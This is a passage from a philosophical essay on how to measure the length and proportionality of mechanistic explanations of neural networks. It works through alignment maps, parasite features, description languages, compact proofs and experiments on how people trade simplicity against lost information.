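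Counting a map's parameters can understate its length, because a single parameter can hold the whole table for the scrambled network if its digits encode the 4,030 bits. We therefore have to count precision too, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between model and errors. Parameter counts can also overstate length, since many settings of a network's weights may give the same predictions. For networks adapted to a new task, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls the relationship between parameter count and effective complexity unclear.

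The online code that Voita and Titov used for probes measures description length without encoding the probe's parameters. If it were used for alignment maps, every intervention whose result the map could not yet predict would add to the length. This would probably give some false matches long descriptions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the 31-million-parameter Pythia model with random weights, its error stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. At 256 interventions per step, that was after about 1.5 million examples, during the map's second pass through its training data.

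Allowing only linear maps is a cruder way to count length, because it adds nothing for any linear map and rules out all others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports doubts that this restriction is too strict and doubts that it is too loose. Small networks trained to repeat sequences can store them in plainly non-linear ways, so the restriction can exclude representations that networks actually use. When it was published, however, the paper could cite no case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Some neuroscientists, facing the same question about brains, think that allowing arbitrary linear maps is already too permissive.

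*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a reason to agree with them. It describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. Someone adds a neuron that records the gender of the sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. Let g be that neuron's value, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be the activation that controls the verb, −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". A linear map can replace n with u = n + g and keep g (the choice of u is my illustration). For "the man", n and g are both −1, so u is −2. For "the woman", n is −1 and g is +1, so u is 0. If a researcher copies u = 0 from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man and leaves g at −1, n becomes 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model continues with "are".

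The map created the connection that makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models when they used a restricted class of linear maps in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Including the map's length in the length of the explanation would not help here, because u = n + g is exactly as short as S = h₁ + h₂. Counting bits rules out maps that contain a lookup table, but rejecting a short false map requires other evidence, such as the fact that the model never uses the gender neuron.

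### A short explanation in one language can be long in another

Every bit count also depends on a choice of language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function only relative to a code, as the length of the shortest hypothesis in that code that produces the function.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

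K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The reason is that a program written in V also runs in U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it. The constant is the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with U and V swapped. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++.

For a file of 27.6 billion bits, such a constant is negligible. But if each interpreter takes 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, two explanations must differ by more than 160,000 bits for the theorem to guarantee that they keep their order in both languages. The explanations of Sophie's pecking were between 1 and 18 bits long. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) similarly argues that the constant prevents anyone from measuring complexity accurately enough to notice the term for running time in Levin's measure,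 even on the timescale of the universe.

The time needed to check a proof is less sensitive to the choice of language. If an interpreter makes every step ten times slower, two proofs whose checking times differed by a factor of 30,000 still differ by about that factor. But proofs that differ by a factor of two could reverse in order if the languages make different operations fast.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s, and it makes a good test for any measure of length. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the ones nobody examines by that date are blue. In English, "green" is the simpler word, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied by imagining people who grow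 up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours. For them, "green" has the longer definition, because a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

Statement length fails this test because the shortest explanation in each language is the one that language already has a word for. The invariance theorem allows the ranking to reverse between languages, because its constant has to cover the length of the definitions needed to translate between them.

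For networks, the effect on predictions is less serious. Someone could propose that a network computes the "quasi-sum" of two numbers, which is their sum for pairs that people have already tested and one more than their sum for all others. A researcher can check whether the network computes the sum or the quasi-sum by running some untested pairs, or by using a proof that covers every pair. The two claims imply different outputs for untested pairs, so this check works whichever language they are written in.

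No such fact can decide between explanations that agree about everything. In the adding network, "first a + b" and "first b + c" both pass every intervention test with a suitable linear map. Written in terms of the units, the map for "first a + b" is h₁ + h₂ and the map for "first b + c" is (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 + h₃, so the first is shorter. But (2h₁ + h₂)/3 equals a, (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 equals b, and h₃ equals c. In a language with a single symbol for each of these three quantities, the two maps have the same length.

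### Whose language

One reply is to fix the description language by convention. If everyone uses the same language, anyone can reproduce a comparison, and nobody can shorten a favourite explanation by inventing a word for it. This works best if people agree on the language before they study the network. But the agreement gives no reason to think that the shorter explanation is better, and a different language might have reversed the result.

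The network's architecture is a less arbitrary source, with units, layers, multiplication and addition as its basic vocabulary. Urdshals and colleagues treat the architecture as knowledge that sender and receiver share, which makes some hypotheses simple and others complex before either party has seen any data. This counts against the quasi-sum, because a network has no built-in operation for "somebody has tested this pair" and would need extra weights to compute one. It also favours a + b over b + c in the adding network, as most people would want.

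But some features of an architecture are also arbitrary. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a multi-layer computation can often be flattened into fewer layers or spread over more, so depth is partly an implementation choice. Some mechanisms also cross layers. A code based on layers would assign different lengths to the same computation depending on how it is arranged across them.

The remaining option is to measure length in the reader's existing concepts. Goodman's own solution was of this kind. He preferred "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used successfully in past predictions, such as "green". Conciseness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense also depends on the reader's background theory. This is the natural choice if the aim is for people to understand the network, but it means that the same explanation gets shorter when its reader learns the relevant mathematics.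 It also counts against any concept that a network uses and people lack, because the concept needs a long description the first time. A reader who learns the concept can then reuse it, just as Sophie's trainer could define red once and apply it to many behaviours.

I think the reader's language and the language of the network's units belong in different parts of an explanation. The algorithm should be in the reader's language, because the reader has to understand it, and the map should start from the network's units, because it has to connect the algorithm to them. The map then translates between the two languages, which is a good reason to count it toward the explanation's length. We still need conventions for details such as how many bits a symbol takes.

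### Three explanations of the adding network

The table applies the measures to the adding network. I assume that the reader already has the weights and that explanations are written in an invented language in which every symbol takes 5 bits. Brute force is "for a b c run", which has five symbols. The partial-sum algorithm is "S = a + b" and "y = S + c", with the map "S = h₁ + h₂". The coarsest explanation is "y = a + b + c". I count only arithmetic as checking work, not comparisons. The partial-sum explanation takes the least work to check, because one only has to add three pairs of weights and compare the rest with 0 or 1. The last row is my own guess. I leave out Kolmogorov complexity because nobody can compute it.

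| Measure | Run every input | Form a + b, then add c | It adds three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables used (parsimony) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Bits to state, without the map | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| Bits to state, with the map | 25 | 75 | 35 |
| Operations to check | 20,000 | 3 | 15 |
| Bits to state plus log₂ of operations, as in Kt | 39.3 | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| Bits needed to correct the outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
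| Human effort | High, and shows no mechanism | Low | Lowest, but shows no mechanism |

In the row based on Kt, brute force scores less than half a bit worse than "it adds three digits". If the language had a single symbol for "every input", brute force would score more than 14 bits better.

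## Does the trade-off give a criterion of proportionality

Suppose people have agreed on what to count as length. Each explanation of a network then comes with two numbers, the length of the proof it supports and the tightness of the bound. A simple argument suggests that these numbers identify the proportional explanation:

1. Leaving out something that makes a difference loosens the bound, because the proof has to assume the worst about it.
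2. Adding something that makes no difference lengthens the proof and leaves the bound where it was.
3. So the proportional explanation is the one at which further detail stops tightening the bound.

The adding network can fit this argument well. If an explanation describes h₁ and h₃ but gives only a range of −9 to 18 for h₂, no proof based on it can certify a single sum. Describing all three units and also tracking a − b, which does not affect the output, adds steps to the proof, which still certifies 100% accuracy. Listing every shade of red would also count against an explanation of Sophie's pecking. Woodward's revised condition could not answer this part of Franklin-Hall's objection.

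### Loose bounds and useful irrelevant details

A loose bound does not show that an explanation has left out something important. Gross and colleagues used the mean+diff trick to double the accuracy they could guarantee, without changing their explanation of the network. Structureless errors also loosen bounds, even when the errors cancel out.

Irrelevant detail can make a proof shorter. The proportional explanation of why 1,022,117 is not prime is that it has a factor other than 1 and itself. Which factor it has makes no difference, just as the shade of red makes no difference to Sophie. But someone who names the factor 1,009 can prove the point with one multiplication, 1,009 × 1,013, while someone who tries the primes in order needs 169 divisions to find it. Similarly, for the adding network, "form a + b, then add c" takes 3 operations to check, while the less detailed "it adds three digits"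 takes 15.

A proof may also have to mention something to show that it doesn't matter. An explanation of how a network picks the largest number can leave out token positions, which hardly affect the accuracy, but a proof has to include a calculation to rule out the possibility that positions change some of the answers. Proof length therefore includes steps showing that something is irrelevant, which a proportional explanation would leave out.

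These exceptions weaken the argument but don't refute it, since better mathematics removes some of them. A separate problem is that further detail rarely stops tightening the bound altogether. In a trained network, each addition usually tightens it slightly less than the one before, so someone has to decide when the gain is too small.

### Three proofs and four rules

An invented case shows what this decision involves. Three explanations of the same network lead to these proofs:

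| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 10^7 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 10^5 | 0.95 |
| Short | 10^4 | 0.80 |

The most cautious rule is dominance, which rejects only proofs that are not on the length–tightness frontier. It would reject a proof that took 10^6 operations to guarantee 0.90, but it can't rank the three proofs in the table. It also never rejects the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0, because no proof is shorter, and it keeps brute force unless another proof reaches the exact accuracy with less work. Neither proof uses an explanation of the network, so a rule that keeps both can hardly be a criterion of proportionality.

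Another rule is to take the shortest proof within a tolerance. If the guarantee has to be at least 0.95, this rule selects the middle proof. An advantage is that rescaling the length, say by taking its logarithm, never changes the result. But the rule doesn't account for how much the work changes when the standard changes slightly. Raising the requirement from 0.95 to 0.96 selects the long proof, which takes a hundred times as much work.

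A weighted sum takes those savings into account. We can score each proof by

bound − λ × log₁₀(length),

where λ is the exchange rate, the amount of guaranteed accuracy that a tenfold reduction in length is worth.

| Proof | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | **0.92** | 0.64 | −0.41 |
| Middle | 0.90 | **0.70** | −0.05 |
| Short | 0.76 | 0.60 | **0.00** |

Each of the three proofs is best at one of these rates. The long proof is best when λ is below 0.02, the middle one when it is between 0.02 and 0.15, and the short one when it is between 0.15 and 0.2. At 0.2 the short proof ties with a trivial proof that takes one operation and guarantees nothing, and above 0.2 the trivial proof is best. The proofs don't determine which λ is right.

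Sometimes we may not need to know λ very precisely. The same formula selects the cubic proof from those of Gross and colleagues whenever λ is between about 0.7 and 12.7 percentage points for a tenfold reduction in length. It selects the brute-force proof below that range and the trivial proof above it. It never selects the ordinary sub-cubic proof, although no other proof in their main comparison beats that one on both measures.

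The weighted sum selects the cubic proof at many different rates, but that proof leaves out most of the mechanism. It relies on little beyond the division into attention, copying and the direct path. Only the sub-cubic proofs use the fact that larger numbers get more attention, which is central to the usual explanation. The cubic proof may be a sensible choice for someone who wants a guarantee that takes little computation to check, but it would be an odd one for someone who wants to know why the network gets the right answer.

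The remaining rule is to find a bend in the length–tightness frontier, where the gains from extra length suddenly shrink. This seems to avoid choosing a rate. A common method is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and take the point farthest above it. Suppose we add a fourth proof, with 10^6 operations and a bound of 0.975.

| Proof | Height above the line, plotting length | Height above the line, plotting log₁₀ length |
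|---|---|---|
| 10^5 operations, 0.95 | 0.148 | **0.087** |
| 10^6 operations, 0.975 | **0.156** | 0.048 |

The bend is at 10^6 operations on an ordinary axis and at 10^5 on a logarithmic one. Both axes are valid, and switching between them changes nothing about the network. The bend also depends on where the curve ends. If we include a brute-force proof with 10^14 operations and a bound of 1, the bend on the logarithmic axis moves from 10^5 to 10^6. So this rule does contain an exchange rate, set by the scale and range of the graph.

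### Inputs and interventions

Proportionality concerns what would happen under interventions, whereas a bound on accuracy concerns the network without interventions. The adding network and the version with different middle units, which adds b and c first, both get every sum right. The same statement about accuracy is therefore true of both, although "form a + b, then add c" describes only one of them.

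According to *Evaluating Explanations*, informative bounds generally require causal-mechanistic explanations. This is reasonable for short proofs, since it is hard to see how a proof could avoid checking every input without using some knowledge of the mechanism. But the mechanism is then a means of proving the bound, so a proof could instead use a description of the network that no researcher would accept as its mechanism, as long as the inequalities held.

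To test the causal claim itself, a bound would have to take a form such as

E[f(A_j(t), M_i(t))] ≥ b.

Here i is a change to the network's activations, and M_i(t) is the network's output on input t after that change. A is the algorithm proposed as an explanation of the network, j is the corresponding change to one of A's variables, and A_j(t) is A's output on t after that change. The score f is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Anyone who states such a bound has to specify which activations can change and to what values, which alignment map pairs i with j, and how likely each combination of input and change is.

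For the adding network, let each change copy h₁ and h₂ from a run on another input. There are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 sources to copy from, or a million combinations. The algorithm that forms S = a + b agrees with the network on all of them, and checking the three pairs of weights is enough to prove it. The algorithm that first forms T = b + c does much worse if we represent T by h₂ + h₃. It agrees with the network only when a − b is the same in both runs, which is true of 6.7% of combinations. No other choice of whole units for T gets above 10%. A bound over interventions therefore separates two algorithms that a bound over inputs would leave tied. (A map that mixes the units can rescue T, so the length of the map still matters.)

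Existing compact proofs contain part of what such a bound needs. A proof that assumes the worst about whatever the explanation omits shows that a certified answer stays correct for any values the omitted parts take within a stated range. This is close to a proved version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and it supports omitting those parts. The proof doesn't show that the parts the explanation cites make a difference, because a bound on accuracy doesn't specify what the network would output if those parts changed.

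Description length has the same limitation when the record contains only ordinary runs. A sender can add the results of interventions to the record, so that an explanation with the wrong intermediate steps needs more corrections. But the researcher decides how many interventions to run, so the sample-size objection applies again.

### Proportionality in bits, with no charge for length

Philosophers of biology have measured causal relationships under interventions without counting the length of an explanation. Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed an information-theoretic approach to proportionality in "Comparing Causes" (*Proceedings of the 15th Congress of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science*, 2017). "Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation" (2023) draws on this literature to compare higher-level causes with lower-level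 ones.

The basic quantity is the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, define it for a cause C and an effect E as

CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)],

where the sum covers every pair of values c and e. The term p(e | do(c)) is the probability of e when someone sets C to c, q(c) is the probability of that intervention, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The result is the average number of bits that the intervention reveals about the effect. To find out what a coarser version of C loses, one subtracts its mutual information from that of the original.

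Suppose someone shows Sophie a chip in one of the 16 shades, chosen at random, and she pecks at the five reds and no others. Knowing the exact shade gives 0.896 bits of information about whether she pecks. Knowing only whether the chip is red gives the same amount, so the coarser variable loses no information about her pecking.

If she refuses shade 7, the exact shade provides 0.811 bits of information and "red or not" provides 0.586. The difference, about 0.226 bits, is the average number of bits needed per trial to correct someone who knows only whether the chip is red. This is lower than the 0.337 bits in the earlier example because the code now allows for errors only on red chips. Mutual information thus gives something like the second part of a two-part code, the bits needed to correct errors, but omits the first part, the bits needed to state the explanation itself.

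Merging values can never increase mutual information, so the finest variable always scores at least as high as any coarser one. In the case without exceptions, red and the exact shade tie, a result that Woodward accepted. Mutual information also ignores how easy a category is to describe, so five scattered shades would get the same score as five neighbouring ones.

The measure depends on the choice of interventions too. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that a cause's specificity, a related property, is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. For example, a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan, each set half the time, gives one bit of information about Sophie's pecking. That is more than red gives when all 16 shades are equally likely, even though the scarlet/cyan variable doesn't show what she does with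 the other 14 shades.

Variation of information does penalise distinctions in the cause that make no difference to the effect. Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* argues that earlier work had mostly captured only one of two meanings of specificity. The measure adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, so a score of 0 means that the two match one-to-one. When Sophie pecks at all reds, "red or not" scores 0 and the exact shade scores 3.10 bits, because you can't tell from a peck which red she saw.

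This gives the ranking that proportionality was supposed to give, but it does so by quantifying the matching condition that Woodward abandoned. Scarlet and cyan also score 0, as does a variable in the adding network that takes the value "nine" whenever the activations would produce 9. Every deterministic network has a variable like this with a perfect score, however complicated its definition. Variation of information penalizes distinctions that don't affect the output, but not long definitions.

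### Betting on a noisy pattern

None of these measures determines how much error to accept in exchange for a simpler description. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that often no further fact settles this.

Dennett's example is a set of images, each made of 900 black and white dots. A program draws each one as five black bars and then adds random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone can think of it. By this standard the bars are real even in an image with 25% noise, because an ideal code needs about 730 bits to list the exceptions, plus a few to describe the bars.

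Dennett then imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time but has to calculate more for each prediction. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich as Brown, because his method lets him make more bets. Dennett sees no reason to declare either of them wrong. Whether to prefer the compact pattern or the accurate one may depend on how quickly people can recognise the pattern, how dangerous errors are, and how much calculation they can do.

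A two-part code would give a more definite answer for a fixed amount of data. If Jones is wrong 25% of the time, correcting his predictions for 900 dots takes about 730 bits, compared with 258 for Brown. Brown's pattern therefore gives the shorter message as long as describing it takes less than 472 bits more than describing Jones's. But this comparison leaves out the work of using the pattern, which was the subject of Jones's reply.

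Accuracy and work can both be measured in money. Suppose each bet wins or loses one dollar and Jones makes 100 bets an hour. At 75% accuracy he gains 50 cents per bet on average, or 50 dollars an hour. Brown gains 90 cents per bet, so he has to make at least 56 bets an hour to overtake Jones. Once they agree that the aim is to earn money, which pattern is better depends on how fast each of them works.

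Dennett also allows for a more troubling case, in which two people find patterns that are equally compact and reliable but sometimes lead to different predictions. Each person treats some of the other's pattern as noise. He concludes that the choice between the patterns would rest on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". This is more than a disagreement about grain, since neither pattern need be a coarser version of the other. An exchange rate between length and errors would not settle the choice if the patterns had the same length and the same number of errors.

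*Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a more realist test, based on whether a short program can compute the interpretation that connects a physical system to the pattern. This resembles counting the alignment map's complexity against an explanation, and it could rule out patterns that exist only because of an elaborate interpretation. But we still couldn't use it to choose between Jones and Brown if both of their interpretations were simple.

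### Blue wings and headache pills

Kinney and Lombrozo tested how people make this choice in six main experiments with 2,364 participants. In the first, 450 adults read about invented mushrooms, insects or rocks. In one group of stories, the larvae of an insect called the Bricofly developed blue wings in 70% of cases in a warm, dry tank and 1% of cases in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant.

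Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various causal claims in a summary. The coarse claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the most favourable detailed claim was that a warm, humid tank does. When humidity made no difference, the coarse claim lost no information. With the other two percentages, it lost 0.01 and 0.06 bits. In the second experiment, 483 adults rated the coarse claim first, and the losses were larger.

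| Experiment | Information lost by the coarse claim | Participants who rated it above the detailed claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 36% |
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 1 | 0.06 bits | 10% |
| 2 | 0 bits | 39% |
| 2 | 0.04 bits | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 bits | 2% |

When the coarse claim lost no information, people rated it slightly higher on average than the detailed claim in both experiments. As the loss grew, they moved towards the detailed claim. A third experiment varied information loss separately from a rival measure, how much a cause changes the probability of its effect, and the ratings followed information loss.

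These results support the idea that people trade simplicity against information, but the preference for simplicity is weak. Even when the extra detail was useless, fewer than four in ten participants rated the coarse claim strictly higher. Their reluctance to lose information is much clearer in the data.

The fourth experiment tested whether it matters what people want to do with the information. In it, 372 participants made decisions about medicines or training programmes. In the medicine version, an ingredient called Reptol came in two types. Type 1 relieved headaches in 85% or 98% of patients and Type 2 in 70%, while another ingredient hardly worked. A manager asked participants to stock every medicine that worked for at least 50% of patients or, in other cases, at least 80%. The distinction between types doesn't affect the decision at the 50% threshold, where participants should stock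 both types of Reptol, but it does at 80%, where they should stock only Type 1.

When the type didn't matter for the decision, participants gave similar ratings to "Reptol causes reductions in the severity of headaches" and the same claim about Type 1. When it did matter, they preferred the detailed claim, and more strongly when the coarse one lost more information. The medicines worked equally well in both conditions, so the difference in ratings came from the decision. The comprehension checks excluded 408 people, more than remained in the final sample, but Kinney and Lombrozo report similar patterns when they included everyone.

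In a fifth experiment, 400 people summarised in their own words what they had learned. Their summaries were coarse more often when the omitted distinction was irrelevant to their decision. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came only from how people rate sentences written by someone else.

Kinney and Lombrozo explain the pattern with the value of lost information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing with the detailed variable instead of the coarse one. In the medicine case, this value is zero at the 50% threshold and positive at 80%. They also prove that it equals the information loss in bits for someone who only wants to predict the effect and receives a particular logarithmic reward for accuracy. On this view, the apparently neutral measure in bits also reflects the purpose of pure prediction.

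However, the value of lost information measures only how much a model's errors matter. Kinney and Lombrozo deliberately give no general measure of how compressed a model is. They count one variable as more compressed than another if it merges some of the other's values, and they don't compare variables that divide things up in unrelated ways. Their theory can therefore identify cases where a coarse model loses no valuable information, such as the medicines at the 50% threshold, but it can't determine how much simplicity would make up for losing information that has some value.

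### Whether a purpose can fix the exchange rate

An account of understanding can include the purpose in its definition. Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that to understand something is to compress information about it so that it can be mentally useful. According to the abstract, a person who understands a phenomenon has a "representational kernel" from which they can generate whatever information about it they need.

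For the adding network, the kernel might be "h₁ + h₂ carries a + b, and the output adds c". A person can use this to work out how replacing both activations changes the output. The brute-force instruction is also short but doesn't let a person do this, so Wilkenfeld's account explains why a short description can fail to give understanding. On this account, the right grain also depends on what a particular person needs and can do in their head.

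The rules for choosing a proof become less arbitrary if the proof's purpose determines how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof. Someone who may use a network only if its accuracy is at least 95% has a reason to take the shortest proof that shows this. Someone who wants to check a network after every hour of training has a fixed amount of computation for each check and should take the tightest proof that fits. If mistakes and computing time both cost money, their prices give the weights for adding the two together.

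The objection is that this abandons what made proportionality attractive, because Yablo's criterion was meant to depend on what Sophie would have done under other conditions, regardless of who was asking. If the answer now depends on budgets and memories, two people can give different explanations of the same network and both be right, and calling an explanation proportional would mean little more than calling it convenient.

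Part of this objection conflates choosing which effect to explain with choosing the grain of the explanation. A purpose can change which effect we want to explain, and proportionality is relative to an effect. In the medicine experiment, "relieves headaches in at least 50% of patients" and "relieves headaches in at least 80%" are different effects. Whether a medicine contains Reptol makes the difference to the first, and whether it contains Type 1 Reptol makes the difference to the second. Once the manager has chosen a threshold, the causal facts determine the right grain exactly, without an exchange rate.

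A purpose can also change which circumstances count. A trainer who uses only scarlet and blue chips can ignore Sophie's refusal of shade 7 without accepting any error in the cases that concern her. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a language model usually handles grammar can leave out a mechanism that affects one input in a million, but someone looking for a hidden fault cannot. Their purposes involve different distributions of inputs, and for each distribution there is a fact about what makes a difference.

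But specifying the question more carefully doesn't settle every choice of grain. A trainer who uses all 16 shades and cares about every peck may still prefer a rule she can remember to one with an exception. She knows that shade 7 makes a difference but decides not to mention it. A researcher makes the same kind of choice when she keeps the partial-sum algorithm for a network whose output also shifts by a hundredth of h₁. No fact about the pigeon or the network shows that they have accepted the right amount of error. They chose the exchange rate between error and simplicity themselves, and it seems better to admit this than to hide the choice in the scale of a graph.

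Given a measure of length, a distribution of inputs or interventions and a value of λ, anyone can still check which of the known explanations scores best. But a researcher who chose λ after comparing the explanations could make any of the three proofs in the invented case score best. Stating the purpose and λ beforehand would prevent that, although people with different purposes would still end up with different grains.
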